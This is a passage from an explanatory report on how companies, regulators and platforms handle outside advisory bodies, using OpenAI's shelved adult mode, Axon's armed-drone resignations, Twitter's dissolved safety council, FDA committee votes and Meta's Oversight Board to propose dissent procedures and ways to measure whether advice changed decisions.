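In early March OpenAI postponed the launch without setting a new date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now", such as improving the model's intelligence and personality, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. OpenAI still intended to release the feature.

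Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the project on hold indefinitely. The company told the newspaper that it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making any product decision, because there wasn't yet enough "empirical evidence". When AFP asked for more, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add", according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that people inside the company had also discussed scrapping the project.

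OpenAI hasn't formally cancelled adult mode. In September 2026, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, a Brazilian newspaper column from Crítica, reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content.

### Why OpenAI stopped

The reports of the halt give at least four reasons for it besides the advisers' earlier objections.

Engineers had trouble building the feature. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when it trained them on data that included such content, they also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that an erotic chatbot fitted the company's mission of benefiting humanity, and one senior employee left over it. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's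 *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). They had a recent example of that risk in Grok, the chatbot made by OpenAI's rival xAI, which had produced fake sexual images of real people, including children.

The company was also dropping other consumer products. It closed Sora, its video app, in the same week and had just scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) quotes Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, who said he would see the decision first as "simply a pure business decision". He thought it was a bad time to alarm potential investors. Jessica Ji, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed instead to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health.

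The timing favours the business explanation. OpenAI continued with adult mode after the council objected in January. By late March its plans had changed, and the change also affected products on which the council is not known to have advised. A company clearing away side projects would probably have dropped adult mode even if its advisers had liked it. Technical trouble explains the earlier delays well but the final halt less well, since engineers can usually keep working on a hard problem if the company still wants the product.

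Some evidence suggests that the advice mattered. OpenAI said it needed research on emotional attachment, the subject of the council's first objection. But staff had also raised that subject, and a company that drops a product for commercial reasons may prefer to give a reason that sounds more responsible.

The advice may also have influenced the decision to halt in a way nobody intended, by being leaked to the press. The Journal reported the council's opposition after the early-March postponement and before the halt, so investors who were already uneasy could read that OpenAI's own advisers had used the phrase "sexy suicide coach". The leak may therefore have had more influence than the meeting, though none of the published accounts shows that it tipped the decision.

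So the case doesn't show how much the advisers influenced the decision. If Altman had answered the council in writing in January, and again in March when the decision changed, outsiders could compare the two answers. As it is, even the council's members may not know whether they persuaded anyone.

### Axon's drones

Members of the ethics board at Axon, the maker of Tasers, resigned. Axon had earlier taken the board's advice, agreeing in 2019 not to put face recognition in police body cameras.

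In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small pilot of Taser-armed drones, which police would use only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. After a long discussion, the board voted 8–4 against the pilot, though the company was free to disagree.

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing armed drones that could be stationed in schools to stop mass shootings. This plan was far bigger than the one the board had just rejected, since it would place drones among children and might let people other than police officers operate them. The board had not reviewed the plan and publicly objected to it.

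Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, paused the project on 5 June. The next day nine board members published their resignation. Smith evidently knew they would resign, because he said when announcing the pause that he regretted that some advisers had chosen to withdraw before the company could address their questions.

The resignations probably helped to stop the project, but how much is unclear. Many people with no connection to the board were also criticizing Smith, and the board's public objection might have been enough without anyone leaving. The resignations certainly showed the public how the company had treated its advisers. In their statement, the departing members described the 8–4 vote, which few people outside Axon would otherwise have heard about.

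Axon lost the advisers who had been most willing to oppose it. It later consulted a new body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, and in 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a company that makes drones for use inside buildings. The purchase doesn't mean that Axon resumed the armed project, but the nine advisers who had studied the subject most critically were no longer advising the company when it made its next decisions about drones.

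### Twitter's council

Twitter's Trust and Safety Council was much larger and looser than Axon's board. Its members, about 100 civil society organisations and experts, had advised the company since 2016 on subjects such as harassment and child exploitation. They were unpaid and had no power over decisions.

The day after he bought Twitter in October 2022, Elon Musk promised a new content moderation council and said he would not make major content decisions or restore banned accounts until it met. In November he began restoring prominent banned accounts without convening the council.

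On 8 December three members of the old council resigned publicly, arguing that users were becoming less safe. Musk accused them of failing to act against child exploitation, and members reported that his attacks brought them abuse and threats. Four days later, less than an hour before the remaining members were due to meet company staff online, Twitter emailed them to say it was dissolving the council because the group was "not the best structure" for getting outside views.

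Resigning drew attention to the members' concerns, but it doesn't seem to have changed any policy, and the people who left suffered personally for it. Staying achieved nothing either. A new owner who doesn't want advice can ignore advisers whether or not they leave. Written terms help a little. If Twitter had owed its council six months' notice and a final report, as the invented youth council's charter requires, Musk could still have closed it, but the members would have had time to publish what they knew.

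Google closed its ethics council in 2019 during a dispute over its members. The three cases suggest that an adviser considering resignation should ask what she could still achieve by staying. A member who has just lost one vote on a narrow question may win the next, as Axon's board had won on face recognition. If the company has stopped bringing decisions to the board, she has much less to lose by leaving. It also helps to leave as a group and to publish the reasons before the company gives its own version.

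### How often a regulator overrules its advisers

A few famous disputes can't show how often companies reject advice, and AI companies don't publish enough for anyone to calculate a rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does publish enough. It asks committees of outside specialists about some of the medicines and medical devices it regulates, but it doesn't have to follow their advice.

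Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, examined votes from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 88% of 298 votes. The figures for new drugs were:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA followed it | FDA departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 97% | 3% |
| Against | 67% | 33% |

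The FDA approved about one in three of the new drugs its advisers had voted against, but hardly ever refused one they supported.

An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), found a different pattern in 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015, on devices and other products as well as drugs. The FDA went against the advice 22% of the time. It was stricter than the committee in three quarters of those cases and more lenient in the rest.

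The studies cover different products and years, and they may treat delays differently. If the FDA first refuses a drug its committee recommended and approves it two years later, one researcher could reasonably count that as a disagreement and another as an agreement. Both studies found that the FDA follows its advisers in roughly eight or nine cases out of ten. They provide much weaker evidence on whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers.

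Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA departed from the advice more often when the committee was divided. The FDA is therefore less likely to overrule a unanimous objection, like the one reported at OpenAI, but it has overruled a nearly unanimous one. In November 2020, ten of the 11 members of a committee considering aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, voted that one favourable trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. The other member was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June by a different route, because it cleared a protein from the brain, which the FDA judged reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. The manufacturer announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

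The comparison with AI companies is loose for three reasons. FDA committees generally meet in public, and the agency publishes the evidence they receive, so the public can see when it overrules them. The law specifies what the FDA has to establish before it approves a drug, but no law defines how safe an erotic chatbot has to be. The agency also chooses which products to send to a committee, and tends to choose difficult ones.

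Most importantly, the FDA earns nothing from drug sales, though companies pay it fees for reviewing their drugs. An AI company that overrules an objection gets the revenue from the product, which is a reason to expect it to overrule objections more often than the FDA does. A company that wants to show otherwise should report its record in the same two rows. Suppose its advisers recommend adding a warning or improving some wording 16 times, and recommend against launching four times. If the company accepts the 16 recommendations and rejects the four, it can truthfully say that it follows 80% of the advice it gets, even though it launched every time its advisers recommended against it.

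### A procedure for dissent

A company can't prevent these disputes, but it can agree with its advisers in advance on how to handle them. The youth council's charter already gives the council time to advise and requires the company to respond before a launch, but serious objections need a few more rules.

The company and its advisers should first agree on what the advisers may say publicly, ideally before a disagreement arises. A reasonable rule lets advisers disclose at any time that they objected, along with their general reasons, but not the technical details of an unreleased product. The views of OpenAI's council were reported through a leak, so the public got a memorable phrase but not the full argument, and OpenAI couldn't easily answer advice it had never published. The rule should also cover earlier drafts. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, it wanted to show how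 the company had followed up on one of METR's recommendations, but it had to remove a comparison with a draft because OpenAI considers drafts confidential.

Advisers should then write down their objection themselves, because a staff member who summarises a meeting will tend to soften what people said, often without meaning to. "This could encourage a suicidal teenager to stop talking to her family" may become "members raised some concerns about engagement", which the person deciding would read very differently. The record should also include the arguments of members who disagreed with the majority, since the four who supported Axon's pilot may have had good reasons.

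The reply should come from the person who makes the decision, because a liaison officer would be giving their own understanding of the reasons. It also needs to answer the objection the advisers made. For example, a reply to OpenAI's council that described only improvements in age checks would not have addressed dependency among adults. OpenAI has shown that it can answer objections directly, as it did on gpt-oss.

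If the company rejects the advice, it should wait before going ahead. Two weeks is enough for the advisers to point out a mistake in the reply and for the decision-maker to calm down. The waiting period has to cover announcements as well as launches. Altman and Axon both publicly committed to products that didn't exist yet, so a rule covering only launches would have applied too late in both cases.

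Advisers also need a way to reach the board of directors without going through the manager they disagree with. This matters most when the chief executive wants the product, as at OpenAI and Axon, because only the board can overrule him. Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, has such a route, but OpenAI's announcement of the well-being council doesn't mention one. Directors may want the product as much as the chief executive does, but they would at least hear the objection directly from the advisers.

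The company should keep this procedure for serious matters, or it will wear everyone out. The youth council's clause might read:

> This clause applies when two thirds of the Council's members oppose a feature, or when any member warns in writing that it could cause death or serious injury. The members write their own objection, including any minority view. The person who will decide answers each reason in writing. If that person rejects the advice, the Company may not announce or launch the feature for 14 days. During that time any three members may put their case to the board of directors in person. Members may say publicly at any time that they objected and give their general reasons, but will keep unreleased technical details confidential. The Company may switch off or restrict a feature at any time.

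The clause lets any single member trigger the waiting period, because the one person on the council who has run a crisis service may see a danger that the other eight don't. A stubborn member could therefore delay every feature by two weeks. If a member did this repeatedly, the company could ask the council to require a second signature.

### A decision log

Suppose the invented company wants its chatbot to bring up a teenager's past self-harm without waiting for her to mention it. The limit it set early in the project was harmful reminders in 5% of test conversations. The clinicians have now read 200 conversations and found six harmful reminders, or 3%. The head of product plans to decide on 8 February 2027. The log might look like this:

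| Date | Who | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Head of safety | Sent the council the test results and launch plan |
| 22 January | Council, 7 votes | "Do not launch. None of the test conversations involved a shared phone or tablet. A brother or a parent could read the reminder first." |
| 22 January | Council, 2 votes | "Silence can look like indifference. Try it with a small group, under clinical supervision." |
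| 29 January | Head of product | Rejected the advice. The harmful share is 3%, below our limit of 5%. Shared devices are rare among our users. The 14-day wait starts today. |
| 1 February | Council | "Six cases in 200 are compatible with a true rate of more than 6%. What is your evidence that shared devices are rare?" |
| 3 February | Head of product | We have none. I relied on a survey of adults. |
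| 9 February | Board of directors | Heard three council members and the head of product. Asked for a decision that doesn't depend on the survey. |
| 12 February | Head of product | Will launch memory without reminders about self-harm. Will plan a supervised trial with teenagers who don't share a device. Review on 1 September. |

The entry from 3 February is the most useful. The head of product had believed what he wrote on 29 January, and nobody would have found the mistake if he had only told the council that he had considered its views carefully. The council didn't get everything it wanted either, since only the two members in the minority had asked for a trial. The head of product could adopt their idea because someone had written it down.

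The dispute moved his decision from 8 February to 12 February, a delay of four days.

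## Judging whether outside advice changed anything

The council fairly clearly changed the invented company's decision, since the log shows that the head of product first rejected its advice in writing and later accepted it. Real companies rarely publish such records, so outsiders have to work out what would have happened without the advice.

### The counterfactual test

Outside advice influenced a decision if the company would have decided differently without it. This test is counterfactual because it compares the actual decision with a hypothetical one. The difference can be a cancelled product, a later launch, a launch in fewer countries or a different default setting.

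The number of times an advisory body met doesn't show whether it influenced anything, though companies often cite it. A council could meet 12 times and have its advice ignored every time. Famous members may give good advice, but their reputations don't show whether the company followed it. Thank-you notes don't show this either, because companies may also thank people whose advice they reject.

Advice can be valuable without passing the test. If a psychiatrist checks a sound plan and approves it, the company can launch with more confidence. A product manager who knows a child psychologist will read the plan may also remove the worst idea beforehand, in which case the psychologist has changed the product without making a recommendation that anyone could count.

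### Six measures and their traps

Nobody can observe the decision that a company would have made without advice, but several measures give clues:

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations answered | Whether the company replies as it promised | "We are assessing this" counts as an answer |
| Share adopted | How often the company and its advisers ended up agreeing | It includes work the company had already planned |
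| Share verified in the product | Whether the change exists | It favours changes to published text, which are easy to see |
| Time from advice to change | Whether the company treated the advice as urgent | The fastest changes may have been under way already |
| Share of advice that came before the decision | Whether the advice could have mattered | The official decision may come long after the real one |
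| Changes the company did not already favour | Whether the advice changed anyone's mind | The company usually supplies the evidence of what it favoured |

Meta's Oversight Board publishes enough to show how much the first three can differ. The Board's review of its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, credits Meta with keeping its promise to respond publicly to recommendations. But its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 26 recommendations as omitted or reframed, meaning that Meta gave no answer or answered a different point.

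In one reframed recommendation, the Board asked Meta to report on how it had enforced all its rules during COVID-19, but Meta replied about its efforts against COVID-19 misinformation. Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, in *Burden of Proof*, attribute this partly to the Board, which had put several requests into one recommendation and hadn't said what would count as success. A conversation later cleared up the misunderstanding.

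The share of recommendations Meta has adopted depends heavily on what the Board counts, and the Board's figure of 74% covers very different results. By August 2025 the Board had public evidence that Meta had fully implemented 60 of the 317 recommendations, or 19%, and partly implemented 47, or 15%. Another 89 were in progress. For a further 47, Meta said it had done the work or had already been doing it, but published no proof. In its five-year review the Board nevertheless wrote that Meta "has implemented 75%" of its recommendations. The Board, like Meta, has a reason to prefer the higher number, because it makes the Board look effective.

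The company and its advisers can disagree about whether a recommendation was implemented. In an Oversight Board table, one recommendation on appeals against the removal of adult nudity has the label "Implemented fully", apparently Meta's own description, but the Board classes it in the same row as declined after a feasibility assessment. Meta's definition of partial implementation is also generous, because it covers any work "related to the board's guidance".

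Asking for proof helps, but it favours simple changes. As of December 2023, about half of the recommendations that the Board had verified as fully or partly implemented concerned content policy, where Meta often only had to edit a public page. Recommendations on how Meta enforces its rules made up 29% of the verified group but 47% of those still in progress. Shiffman and colleagues explain that enforcement changes usually cost more, involve several teams and can only be verified with internal data. A company could therefore raise its share of verified recommendations by editing web pages.

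### Whether a change had any effect

A verified change may still make little difference to users. In one case the Board advised Meta to allow an Iranian protest slogan that literally means "death to Khamenei" but that protesters use to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta said it had followed the advice but gave no evidence, so the Board counted public posts itself. It found nearly 30% more posts with the slogan on Instagram after its decision, but no statistically significant difference on Facebook.

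In its five-year review, the Board attributes the Instagram increase to the change and leaves out the Facebook result. The increase was too large to be explained by chance, but the change may not have caused it, because people also post more protest slogans when there are more protests. Comparing the slogan with a similar one that Meta had always allowed would have helped to separate the effect of the change from the effect of the protests.

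### Timing

Slow changes are hard to attribute to outside advice because so much else happens in the meantime. In January 2021 the Board first recommended that Meta align the rules of Facebook and Instagram. Meta had not done so by December 2023, but the Board lists unified rules among the changes of 2024 and early 2025. Over those four years Meta could easily have found its own reasons to unify them. Very fast changes are also hard to credit to advice, because large companies seldom design, test and launch something new within days of a meeting.

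Advice given after a decision can only influence later decisions. When Meta loosened its rules on hateful content in January 2025, The Star reported, the Oversight Board complained that the company had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure".

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is a better example, because the advice came before the final version of its experiments. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, which is good evidence that METR influenced the experiments, but the count doesn't measure how much. Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of knowledge about laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model hadn't beaten the expert baseline. The ProtocolQA result could therefore help decide whether OpenAI classed a model as highly capable in biology, so one recommendation about that test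 could matter more than several others combined.

### What the company already wanted

Even when advice is perfectly timed, the timing doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind. The FDA followed 97% of its committees' votes for new drugs but only 67% of their votes against. In a commentary on these figures quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, Kanter wrote that the "FDA appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs". If so, the 97% mostly shows that the committees supported what the agency already wanted to do.

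The votes against approval are more informative. If the agency was inclined to approve a drug but refused it after a negative vote, the advisers probably made a difference. But some of the drugs that received negative votes were bad enough that the agency would have refused them anyway, so the 67% is an upper limit on how often a negative vote changed the result.

### Raising the adoption rate with easy questions

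A company can raise its adoption rate, the share of recommendations it adopts, without becoming more willing to take advice. Suppose its advisers make ten recommendations about whether and when to launch products, and it adopts three. The next year it does the same, but also asks them about the wording of 30 help pages and accepts 29 of their 30 suggestions. Its adoption rate rises from 30% to 80%, though the advisers have no more influence over launches than before.

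Something similar happens without any attempt to mislead. The Nuffield Foundation's *The impact of House of Commons select committees* summarises a study of seven British parliamentary committees between 1997 and 2010. The government accepted around 40% of their recommendations, and a similar share was implemented. But around 40% of the recommendations called for only a small change or none, and the government was more likely to accept calls for small changes. Only about 20% of the recommendations concerned the government's flagship policies.

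Advisers can also raise the acceptance rate themselves by recommending only what they expect the company to accept, as a council might start to do after losing three arguments about launches. To detect this, outsiders should compare the difficulty of the council's recommendations over time. Before the company replies, someone could sort the recommendations by whether they affect wording, need engineering work, or would delay or stop a product. The company should then report a separate rate for each group.

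### Two invented arrangements

Suppose two companies each have an advisory council and publish these results after a year:

| | Council A | Council B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 20 | 15 |
| Adopted | 18 (90%) | 6 (40%) |
| Adopted, but already planned | 17 | 1 |
| Adopted and new | 1 | 5, all costly |

Council A's company had already scheduled 17 of the changes it made, so on this evidence the council accounts for only one. Council B's company spent money on five changes it hadn't planned, such as hiring clinicians to read flagged conversations at night. Council B probably had more influence, despite the lower adoption rate.

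That conclusion depends on what "already planned" means, because companies often drop planned work when money or time runs short. If one in five of Council A's 17 planned changes would have been cut without its support, the council accounts for about 3.4 of them, or 4.4 changes including the new one. If a new law would have forced one of Council B's five changes anyway, that council accounts for only four. The two councils may therefore have had more similar effects than the table suggests.

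The counts also don't show which changes mattered most. Council A's only new change might have stopped the chatbot from giving suicidal teenagers dangerous information, which could outweigh everything Council B achieved. The nine ideas that Council B's company rejected may have been bad, or the company may have rejected good ideas because they threatened its revenue. To find out, an outsider would need to read the recommendations and test the products.

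### What research inside companies has found

Researchers have studied how companies use outside advice, but few have measured its influence. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of how people in industry work on matters such as fairness, privacy and safety. They started with 45 papers they knew, searched academic databases and followed citations. They kept only peer-reviewed studies that had gathered evidence from people working in industry, with a cut-off of August 2025. Two of them annotated the papers, and the whole group helped sort the findings into themes.

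Researchers found that companies had begun to involve outsiders more. Before 2022 there was little evidence that companies asked users to help evaluate AI systems for these problems, but more recent studies describe users testing systems and trying to break them. Clinicians and medical ethicists help evaluate health products, though some worry that pressure to launch quickly and make a profit conflicts with patient care.

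Most users still have little chance to influence the basic design. Companies usually hear from them indirectly, through staff who research users' needs, and only after finalising the main features.

Money and schedules are common obstacles, because good specialists are expensive and have little free time. In two of the studies, staff tried to bring in experts to evaluate models but failed because the budget was too small and the timetables didn't match. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give this kind of work a lower priority than building products.

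Confidentiality also makes it harder to consult outside experts. Every health care study in the review described developers who struggled to share internal data with clinicians or other medical specialists because of privacy and compliance rules. Managers are also reluctant to show outsiders unfinished features without a clear procedure for handling the risks. Companies could partly solve this by agreeing on confidentiality terms before they have a feature to discuss. Otherwise, negotiations can take up the weeks when advice would be most useful.

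Deng and colleagues also warn of "symbolic compliance", where a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a rule without changing what it does. They cite research on American employers, who responded to vague anti-discrimination laws by creating internal procedures that courts treated as evidence of good faith, even when the employers' practices stayed the same. An advisory council could serve a company in the same way, so the existence of a council is weaker evidence of outside influence than a changed decision.

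The review identifies obstacles much better than it shows what advice achieves. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews and only two reported controlled experiments. A developer may tell an interviewer that a clinician's advice led to a change, without knowing that managers had approved the change a month earlier. Companies that let researchers talk to their staff may also take this work more seriously than others.

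Few of the studies concern generative AI, so it is uncertain how well the findings apply to the laboratories that build the most capable models. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where money is probably less of an obstacle but secrecy and speed may be bigger ones. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. They know the subject well, but they were partly assessing their own field and, in five cases, their employer's industry. Bias is less of a worry because their findings are hardly flattering to that industry.

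### Evidence that would settle more

The most useful step takes little effort. Before the advice arrives, the decision-maker writes down what they intend to do, why, and how sure they are. They attach the current engineering schedule and budget, and give a dated copy to someone outside the product team. Anyone who has both this record and the final decision can then see what changed. A company could cheat by recording a worse plan than its real one and then appearing to give way, but it would also have to fake the schedule and budget.

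Large companies could also run an experiment. Suppose a company picks 200 minor features and has an expert network review a random half before it makes a provisional decision on each. The network reviews the other half after that decision but before launch. If the company departs from its recorded plan for 45 of the first 100 features and 20 of the other 100, early advice probably changed about 25 of the first 100 decisions. With groups of this size, the true figure could plausibly be from 12 to 38. The method wouldn't work for rare, important decisions, such as whether to release a dangerous model.

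Companies should also publish the recommendations they receive alongside their replies. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* describes a good model. The Board checks whether Meta has addressed every part of a recommendation, given a timeline and committed to action, and assigns Meta's progress to one of seven categories. The Board limits each recommendation to one change and specifies what evidence would show that Meta has made it. An AI company could also record whether it had already planned each change, and could hold back entries about unreleased products until launch.

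Finally, someone independent should check the product a year later. A new model can unintentionally undo an improvement, as OpenAI's lower scores on its mental health tests suggest. The evaluator should test the product as an ordinary user would and look again at the rejected recommendations. The Board thinks publicising a problem sometimes leads Meta to fix it, even after Meta has declined the original advice.

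A follow-up needs figures from before the change. After the Board advised Meta to stop wrongly removing posts about breast cancer symptoms, Meta reported that improved software had sent 2,500 posts to human reviewers over 30 days in 2023 instead of deleting them automatically. Meta couldn't give the total since the software was improved in 2021 because it hadn't kept the data, and it didn't say how many breast cancer posts it removed altogether. Nobody can tell from the published figures whether the improved software fixed most of the problem or a small part of it. When a company accepts a recommendation, it should decide what to measure and save the starting figures.

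### Warning signs

An outsider can look for these signs in announcements, launch pages and archived copies of old web pages. Each may have an innocent explanation, but several together are a good reason to doubt that the advice changed much:

- The company names its advisers but not the decisions they will advise on.
- It announced the product, or a launch date, before the advisers first discussed it.
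- It publishes an adoption rate without the list of recommendations.
- Its adoption rate combines finished changes with work in progress and things it already did.
- Every change it credits to advisers concerns wording or tone, and none cost much or delayed a launch.
- It has never published an example of advice it rejected, with its reasons.
- The advisers repeat the same recommendation year after year while the company is still "assessing" it.
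- Names disappear from the list of members without a date or an explanation.
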